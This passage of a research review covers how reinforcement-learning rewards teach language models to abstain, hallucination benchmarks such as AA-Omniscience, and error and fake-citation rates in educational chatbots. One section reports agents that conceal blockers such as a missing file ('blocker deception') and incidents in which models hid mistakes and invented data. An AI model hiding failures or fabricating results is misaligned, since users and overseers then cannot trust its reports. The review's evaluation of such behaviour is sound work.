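Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, makes a gradual adjustment instead. It starts from the three-way reward and calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that were right. It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, which encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. Pan and colleagues add this term after calculating the advantages because a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group mean and so weaken the signal from right answers.

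The advantages for the two groups of eight replies show how the methods differ:

| Reward | One right, five wrong, two abstentions | Six wrong, two abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | Right +2.65, wrong −0.38, abstention −0.38 | All 0 |
| Three-way | Right +2.12, wrong −0.71, abstention +0.71 | Wrong −0.58, abstention +1.73 |
| KARL | Right +2.65, wrong −0.38, abstention −0.38 | Wrong −0.58, abstention +1.73 |
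| TIAR | Right +2.12, wrong −0.71, abstention +1.37 | Wrong −0.58, abstention +2.73 |

KARL's reward has the same effect as a right-or-wrong reward when a group contains a right answer, and the same effect as the three-way reward when every attempt is wrong. The new reward alone therefore doesn't remove the trap, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use right-or-wrong rewards, which don't push the model towards abstaining when every attempt is wrong. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward.

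When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. When they used only KARL's reward from the start, the final model gave fewer right answers (36.0%, compared with 42.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards).

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions:

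| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Example answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues' claim that KARL reduces hallucination without sacrificing accuracy is true compared with the untrained model. But the right-or-wrong reward produced 13.6 points more right answers than KARL, so KARL abstains on some questions that Llama could have learned to answer.

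The best result in the table depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses less than about half a mark, the right-or-wrong reward scores highest. KARL scores highest for penalties between about 0.5 and 1.5, and the three-way reward does from there up to about 3. Above that, a program that always abstained would beat all of them.

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with TIAR and tested them on AbstentionBench, a broad test of abstention. They compared methods by *abstention F1*, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. They report that TIAR scored best in five of six categories, but this includes any category where it won or tied on either model. Across the 12 comparisons (six categories for each model), TIAR came first alone in three and tied for first in two. For Llama, it beat the three-way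 reward on only 17 of the 31 question sets.

TIAR's advantage over the three-way reward is therefore small, and it may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run. Pan and colleagues also do not show that TIAR prevents collapse. They trained for only 20 steps, and when every attempt is wrong, TIAR rewards abstaining even more than the three-way reward does.

### Always answering and reporting a confidence

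A different approach is to make the model answer every question and say how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard way to grade forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

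| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The model gets the most reward by reporting its true chance of being right. The rewards follow the order in OpenAI's ranking, from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong answer at the bottom, but they don't include one for declining to answer.

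This reward doesn't encourage the model to give hopeless answers on purpose and truthfully report a confidence of zero. If the stated confidence is accurate, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so a hopeless answer earns 0 and any answer with a better chance of being right earns more.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be uncertain. The calibration error, here the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with their own reward. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

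Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward but give correctness more weight than confidence. With Damani and colleagues' equal weights, the average reward p² is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little by improving. Che and colleagues mainly argue that the model should always answer during training, which prevents groups made up entirely of "I don't know". Once the model is in use, separate software withholds any answer whose confidence is too low.

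This also lets a hospital and a quiz app set different thresholds for the same model. Moon's separate program divided the work in the same way. Such a model has learned to estimate its chance of being right rather than to say "I don't know", and the software abstains when the estimate falls below the threshold.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Che and colleagues' method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. But the researchers measured confidence with a small classifier that read the model's hidden state. They did not test whether the model could state its confidence equally well in words, which is what a chatbot user would see.

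### What fewer errors cost

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used medical entrance exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth. If r is the reward for abstaining, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

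| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Che and colleagues' theory fits these results well. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it could not abstain. At a threshold of 50% or more, it would therefore do better on average by declining every question than by answering every question, and at those thresholds it stopped answering most or all of them. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and kept answering. The same reward can make one model suitably cautious and lead another to decline most or all questions. But the comparison covers only two models and about 100 test questions,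 so the exact percentages are not reliable.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors "without severe accuracy degradation", but this understates the accuracy lost at the highest reward in the table. That reward cut Qwen's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. Qwen lost about nine right answers for every ten errors it avoided. It was right on 82% of the questions it still answered, up from 67.5%, so it was not abstaining at random. That might be better for a patient who would act on the answer, but a student revising for the exam would lose a lot of correct information.

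Open-ended maths problems caused the opposite difficulty. Granite almost never abstained on them before training, even when told that it could, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After reinforcement learning, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. To make abstentions more common, Jha and colleagues first trained a copy on medical exam questions, replacing 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the maths problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Per hundred problems, it gave eight fewer wrong answers than the first version, but also 31 fewer right ones.

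Jha and colleagues chose the 30% at random, so these examples contained no information about what the model knew. The random version still did better on the maths problems than a version based on R-Tuning, which got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues think R-Tuning did worse because it made the model abstain far too often (about 60% of the time) before reinforcement learning began.

### Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects?

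A developer can't train a model on every subject that people will ask about, so abstention has to carry over to new ones. KARL provides the most encouraging evidence that it can. After training on NaturalQuestions, Llama's wrong answers on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and its right answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 35.0% wrong to 21.8%, with almost no change in right answers. The three-way reward reduced Llama's wrong answers on BioASQ further, to 4.0%, but it also reduced right answers to 39.0%.

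On ARC-Challenge, where R-Tuning had failed badly, Llama with KARL got 80.0% right and declined only 9.1%. Reinforcement learning may connect "I don't know" to a general internal sign of uncertainty, while R-Tuning may mostly teach the phrase. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues didn't examine the model's internal activations.

Calibration of stated confidence also carries over to new kinds of questions, but less well. On six sets of questions unlike those in HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Its stated confidence still differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, which makes it a poor basis for a strict threshold.

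Shi and colleagues report what looks like the largest transfer. They replaced 10% of their maths problems with unanswerable versions, usually with a missing or vague condition, and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable problems in a separate maths collection and 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", up from 1% in both cases. Accuracy on ordinary maths problems usually fell by no more than five points. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

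The result for factual questions is less impressive because all of them were unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still answered ordinary factual questions. A model that has learned to look for missing information might also still guess a stranger's birthday, because nothing is missing from the question.

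Nearly all of these experiments use questions with short answers, which a grader can mark as right, wrong or an abstention. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards are less suited to long answers. If a student asks a model to explain the French Revolution, it may write several paragraphs that get the causes right but include an invented date. The model should leave out or flag that date rather than decline the whole question, but a single reward for the whole reply doesn't identify which part was wrong.

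## How often do current models answer when they should abstain?

On hard factual questions, the leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they answer when they should abstain. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 11% of the time and otherwise abstains or gives only part of the answer. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which gets more questions right, the figure is about 69%. Both results come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions.

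### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

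In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this version with v1.1, a set of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools, and see each question once. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Three figures follow from these marks:

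- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The net score amounts to an error penalty of 1.

### What the hallucination rate measures

A model's hallucination rate is its wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't get right, not as a share of all its answers. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 answered 37% of all questions wrongly. It didn't get the right answer on 43% of questions, so its hallucination rate was 37 ÷ 43, or 86%. Of its answers marked simply right or wrong, about 39% were wrong.

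The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, still gets 25 wrong and abstains on 5, so its hallucination rate rises to 83%.

A low rate can be just as misleading, because a program that always abstained would score 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%.

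### The figures for late 2026

The table shows three figures for each of several leading models. Artificial Analysis published at least two of the three for each model, and the rest can be calculated from the definitions above. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how long a model works on a question before it replies.

| Model | Version and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
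|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1, spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | v1, September 2026 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1, September 2026 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

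On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. O4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the same kind of trade-off on SimpleQA, but Fable and Gemini are among the strongest models available.

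Small differences in the table may not mean much. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June, but its September figures for the same model work out to 43. Some answers in the Claude results also came from an older or less capable Claude than the one being tested, because Anthropic reroutes requests that its safety systems flag. This happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, when Artificial Analysis first ran Fable 5 on its whole set of benchmarks.

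The November leaderboard predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A Chinese press report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), lists scores on Artificial Analysis's composite index of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. It also describes developers' complaints that GPT-6.2 hallucinates more, but first impressions on release day are weak evidence.

The composite score is a poor measure of hallucination. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This gives developers a reason to reduce errors, which most leaderboards have not done. But if a model like Fable 5.1 replaced an abstention with a correct answer, its hallucination rate would rise along with its accuracy, because the rate's denominator would include fewer questions. With the figures in the table, the two changes would roughly cancel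 out in the composite score.

### What the developers report

OpenAI's own hallucination figures are much lower. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% later the same day, and kept changing them afterwards. OpenAI said it made the fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users can get.

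Artificial Analysis measured the same two models on AA-Omniscience and got 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026)). These percentages are high partly because the benchmark uses hard questions and leaves right answers out of the denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, instead covers hallucination in cases that users had flagged.

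Both companies' figures show Astra hallucinating much less than Sol. That agreement is better evidence than either percentage alone, especially since OpenAI kept revising its figure. Neither figure predicts how often an ordinary user will receive a false answer.

Anthropic's reporting can be less specific. The summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 system card describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

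### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, which a large enough model might know. Students also ask questions that no model could answer as they stand. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected such questions from 20 datasets. The main kinds are below, with examples added here for illustration:

- **Unknown answers:** "What will the population of Peru be in 2090?"
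- **Missing details:** "How long does the train take?", with no route given.
- **False premises:** "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?"
- **Subjective questions:** "Which is the best Shakespeare play?"
- **Outdated information:** "Who is the current champion?", when the answer may have changed since training.

For some of these, a good reply can go beyond declining by asking for the missing route or pointing out that Einstein accepted the prize.

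Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models of the time and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at it on average, with declines even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. The result fits what Shi and colleagues found with right-or-wrong rewards.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved but still don't abstain.

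It is less clear whether the models of late 2026 still have this weakness. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show that a strong model can decline a large share of the questions it can't answer. But a model can learn to recognise that it has forgotten an obscure legal case without learning to notice that a maths problem lacks a number, so a good score on AA-Omniscience doesn't show that the weakness is gone. The AbstentionBench results come from models more than a year old, so the 24% figure should not be applied to current ones.

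### What web search changes

Many chatbots can search the web before they reply, so they can copy a fact from a page instead of recalling it. This helps most with facts that are online but the model never learned or only partly learned, such as little-known people's birthdays and journal volume numbers. It also helps with anything that changed after training.

But search helps only if the model, or the software around it, runs one. A model that mistakes a familiar name for a known fact may not search. Jackson and colleagues argue that well-calibrated models are better suited to using tools, and this is one reason why. Search also can't find an answer that doesn't exist, and the pages it returns may be wrong or may lack the fact, in which case models sometimes answer anyway.

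Models can also misread a good source. GDP.pdf, another benchmark in the composite index, tests this separately. It gives models the full text of long professional documents (4,592 pages across 100 tasks) and checks their answers against 1,275 criteria. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%.

That sounds worse than it is, because each task has about 13 criteria and a model fails the whole attempt if it misses one. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 91% of them would pass about 30% of the time. Some failures are also omissions rather than false statements. Still, giving a model the right document doesn't guarantee that it will report the contents correctly.

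News is a harder test because an assistant usually has to look up recent events. In late 2025, the European Broadcasting Union reported that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of its test cases, regardless of language or region. That figure is a year old and includes misrepresentations other than invented facts. It shows that many errors can remain when assistants use search, but not how many errors search prevents, because it doesn't compare the same assistant with and without search.

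A search may also fail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test called "Broken Search Tool" among its checks for whether the model deceives users. If the tool returns nothing, the honest reply is that the search didn't work, and any answer from memory should be labelled as such.

### Agents that don't report what went wrong

A broken search tool is one of many obstacles an *agent* can meet. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by opening files and running programs. If a file is missing or a program won't start, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to tell the user what it couldn't do.

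In November 2026 OpenAI reported that in two tests its new GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI calls this problem "blocker deception" and gives it a separate section in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

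Owen (2026), in the press article *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but warns that the headline omits what the model is compared with. The doubling would matter much less if hidden failures were rare to begin with.

These omissions are closer to concealment than to confabulation, because an agent that couldn't open a file has the error message in its record of the task. An agent can also do both, by filling the gap with invented material and not mentioning the gap. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had hidden mistakes and made up data.

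The result is much the same for the person who gets the work. Suppose a student asks an agent to summarise ten articles, but the agent can open only nine. If the summary doesn't mention the tenth, the student has no reason to look for it.

### The trend since late 2025

The best accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% in September. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy correlates strongly with size among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, so part of the gain probably comes from larger models that remember more.

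Errors per question have fallen in some model families but not in others. Google's went from 22% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 5% with Gemini 4 Carbon, on a newer set of questions. OpenAI's roughly halved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points. Anthropic's rose slightly, from 22.0% with Fable 5 to 23.8% with Fable 5.1.

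Error rates when the model doesn't know the answer have diverged even more. They fell sharply at Google and OpenAI but rose from 63.6% to 72.6% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). About 3.5 points of that rise occurred because Fable 5.1 got more questions right, so the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of the remaining questions. The other 5.5 points came from additional wrong answers. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 overall but answered more often when it was uncertain.

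When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI models ranked high mainly because of their accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of only 4.8, and just two other models scored above zero. By November 2026, a Claude model instead had the highest accuracy, and Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates.

Abstention evidently doesn't improve automatically as models become more accurate. It depends on each developer's choices, and a new release can undo earlier progress. A student who asks mainly about well-known subjects will benefit from the rise in accuracy whichever model they use. The choice of model matters far more for obscure questions, since one model may abstain where another makes up an answer.

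## How often do students meet wrong answers and invented sources?

How often students meet wrong answers depends heavily on the tool and the task. In studies of tutoring and feedback tools, about 0.1% to 17% of messages contained an error. Results for references vary even more. In one test, no chatbot invented any of the references in a short list, while in another, 95% of one model's references were invalid.

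Many students who use a general chatbot use it for explanations. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, surveyed an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich. At the start of the course, 54% of 202 students said they had used ChatGPT. At the end, 97% of 32 students who had used ChatGPT before taking the course's mock exam said they used it for explanations. These figures come from a single course, with the mock exam held in January 2024, and the share of students who use chatbots has probably risen since.

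### Tutoring and feedback tools

The lowest error rate comes from a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted for teaching. Google ran it with Eedi, an online mathematics platform, and published the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In May and June 2025, when pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools got a multiple-choice question wrong, LearnLM drafted chat messages to them. A human tutor read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

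The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts they had edited or replaced and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. None taught a false rule of mathematics. In one draft, LearnLM asked for "three numbers" when there were two. In another, it misreported a pupil's answer of "Impossible" as "Certain". A third draft contained stray Chinese characters.

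The true rate may be higher. The review seems to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors changed, so it would miss any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. The reviewers also used a narrow definition of an error. About a third of the edits, roughly 310, were mainly to improve "factual or contextual clarity". Many of those drafts were probably correct but unclear, though a stricter judge might have counted some as errors.

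GPT-4 made more mistakes in Munich, where it commented on the answers of 70 students who took the mock exam online. The software gave it the lecturers' solutions, but 167 of its 2,389 comments (7.0%) still contained at least one error. A researcher who also grades the real exam read every comment, and a colleague checked the ones flagged as wrong. Errors included anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student.

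Most of the errors affected students who needed help. GPT-4 made a mistake in about 11% of its comments on wrong answers, but in less than 3% of its comments on right ones.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from convincing wrong explanations. GPT-4's obvious errors included telling ten students that an answer of 0.3021 euros was wrong because the correct figure was 30 cents, and bringing birds and fish into a question about cats and dogs. Eight comments made a more convincing error, confusing ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal variables, whose categories don't. A student new to statistics has little reason to doubt an explanation like that. Herklotz and colleagues expect the convincing errors to do more lasting harm, but they don't say how many there were.

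A course assistant that looks up the teaching materials did better. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied one based on GPT-4 in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines. They checked 600 of its replies by hand and judged 2.2% wrong and another 5.5% irrelevant or unhelpful. Nearly half the errors were miscalculations. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the assistant, so an independent check would be useful.

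Students asked this assistant more than 20,000 questions in the spring semester of 2024. If the sample's error rate holds for all those questions, it gave more than 400 wrong answers, or a little under one for each of its 589 users. Students used it heavily between 6 p.m. and 1 a.m., when probably no teacher was around to correct it.

A law chatbot at the University of Wollongong in Australia did much worse. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) describe building SmartTest, which also ran on GPT-4, and testing it in a criminal law course in late 2023. They gave it the questions and a guide to the answers, and students talked to it for up to ten minutes. The researchers read the transcripts and found at least one error in 64 of 178 conversations (36%).

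The error rate depended strongly on the type of question. In three rounds with hypothetical criminal cases, between 40% and 54% of conversations contained an error. In two rounds with short-answer questions, the rate fell to 27% and then to 6%, when the answers were only a few words long.

Alimardani and Jane counted it as an error if SmartTest praised an incomplete answer before giving the full one, which other judges might accept. Some errors were blatant, though. In one exchange, SmartTest praised a student's correct answer and then asked how much a guilty plea would reduce a sentence. The student typed "yay" in response to the praise, and SmartTest told the student that "yay" was absolutely correct.

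Alimardani and Jane later gave six newer OpenAI models five conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly. They concluded that newer models are not always better, but only o1-mini scored worse than GPT-4 overall, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 beat it by an average of about two points on a five-point scale. Because the test used only conversations in which GPT-4 had failed, it couldn't show whether the newer models make mistakes that GPT-4 avoided. The newest model tested dates from February 2025.

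The highest error rate per message comes from a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) observed 23 German children aged 9 to 13 in December 2025. The children shared their screens with Gemini and asked it aloud for help with tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks.

Gemini made a central factual error in 199 of its 1,170 replies about the tasks (17%), or nearly nine per child in one lesson. For example, it told one child to look for the orange "repeat" block among the blue blocks. Another 19% of the replies were imprecise or misleading.

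Gemini was even worse at noticing the children's mistakes. It missed the mistake in 371 of the 603 replies where there was one to discuss (62%). When one child said that the program hadn't worked at all, Gemini replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square." Two of the researchers judged about a fifth of the material together, and one of them, who also taught the classes, judged the rest.

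Before the lessons, this teacher had tested Gemini in a quiet room by describing typical errors to it. Factual errors were almost as common in that test (15%), but Gemini missed existing mistakes in only 16% of the relevant replies. The children gave Gemini much less information. Half of their prompts had six words or fewer, and the most common was "yes". Google also updated the model between the test and the lessons, so the children's prompts may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a careful adult's test seems a poor guide to how well such a tool will help a ten-year-old.

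### How errors add up

A low error rate per message can be misleading, because a student reads many messages. If each message has a probability e of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of meeting at least one error in n messages is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

LearnLM's error rate per message, e, is 5/3,617, or about 0.14%. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is about 7% in a conversation of 50 messages and about 50% over 500 messages, which a regular user might reach in a school year. The trial's sessions were much shorter, averaging no more than about eight drafts, so around one in a hundred would have contained an error.

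The same formula gives these results for the other tools with a rate per message:

| Tool and subject | Messages with an error | At least one error in 10 messages | At least one error in 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, school mathematics | 5 of 3,617 (0.14%) | 1% | 7% |
| Course assistant, computer science | 13 of 600 (2.2%) | 20% | 67% |
| GPT-4, statistics exam | 167 of 2,389 (7.0%) | 52% | 97% |
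| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Scratch | 199 of 1,170 (17%) | 84% | Over 99.9% |

In practice, errors cluster in certain exercises and with certain students. In Munich, 64 of the 167 errors came from two of the 38 exercises. In one of these, GPT-4 kept using an old table of data after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for whether someone had children as the number of children. In the Scratch lessons, the share of fully correct replies ranged from 46% for one child to 94% for another.

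When errors cluster like this, fewer conversations contain an error than the formula predicts, but those that do tend to contain several. Clustered errors can also give many students in a class the same wrong explanation. The error about the old table affected 34 of the 70 students in Munich, and two of them who compared their feedback would have found that it agreed.

### Why LearnLM's result doesn't apply to general chatbots

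LearnLM's low error rate is weak evidence of what happens when a student asks a general chatbot an open question. The platform gave LearnLM the question, the wrong answer the pupil had chosen and the misconception behind it. LearnLM then had to help the pupil find the mistake, usually in a single line and without giving away the answer. Its instructions included example replies such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?", which contain hardly any claims that could be wrong.

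A student who asks ChatGPT about the causes of the First World War doesn't give it an answer key, and nobody checks the reply before the student reads it. The reply may contain dozens of names, dates and causal claims, any of which could be false. Google and Eedi acknowledge that their trial provides only limited evidence about subjects that depend more on interpretation, such as history and literature.

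Giving a model the answers isn't enough to prevent errors. GPT-4 had the answers in both Munich and Wollongong and still made mistakes. The difficulty of the task also matters. At Wollongong, the share of GPT-4's conversations with errors fell from about half to 6%, mainly because the questions became simpler. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better in both courses.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark is closer to a student asking a factual question without supplying any material. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 5% of its questions wrongly, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% wrongly. The questions are hard, so the error rate for ordinary coursework should be lower, but it is probably still well above LearnLM's 0.14% because a chatbot's reply usually makes many more factual claims than a LearnLM message.

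### Invented references

References are a special problem because each one contains several details that must all be right. In November 2025, news reports said that ChatGPT invents or garbles more than half of its citations. This matches the results of Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders, and looked up all 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them (20%). Another 64 (36%) referred to real works but contained errors, so 99 (56%) were faulty.

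The abstract gives a higher figure, "nearly two-thirds", which seems to be a mistake. The discussion section says 77 of the real references contained errors, but 77 is the number of accurate ones.

GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are both less well known and less studied. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalled the most-cited papers best.

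Many of the invented references would pass a quick check. GPT-4o gave 33 of them a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article online, and 21 of those codes led to a real article on something else. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so another run could have produced somewhat different numbers.

#### Tests of newer models

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, found fewer invented references but many wrong details. In February and March 2026, they asked ChatGPT-5 five times about each of 70 recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines, with web search available. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 195 (7%) were fabricated and only 49% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 replies contained no faulty references.

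This was a strict test. The graders, who were medical students, counted a study as fabricated if it was missing from PubMed, a large index of medical research, so they may have counted a few real studies as fabricated. They also marked a reference as wrong if its PubMed number was incorrect. This was the most common error, and few students outside medicine would care about it. But wrong titles were almost as common, affecting 31% of the references. ChatGPT-5 sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies, as GPT-4.1 had done with papers on generative adversarial networks.

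Models have improved since the early days of ChatGPT. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Progress since then is harder to measure because studies cover different subjects and request references in different ways. Even within one specialty, intensive care for neurological patients, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that the rate varied between topics, though it covered only ten topics and describes the pattern as tentative.

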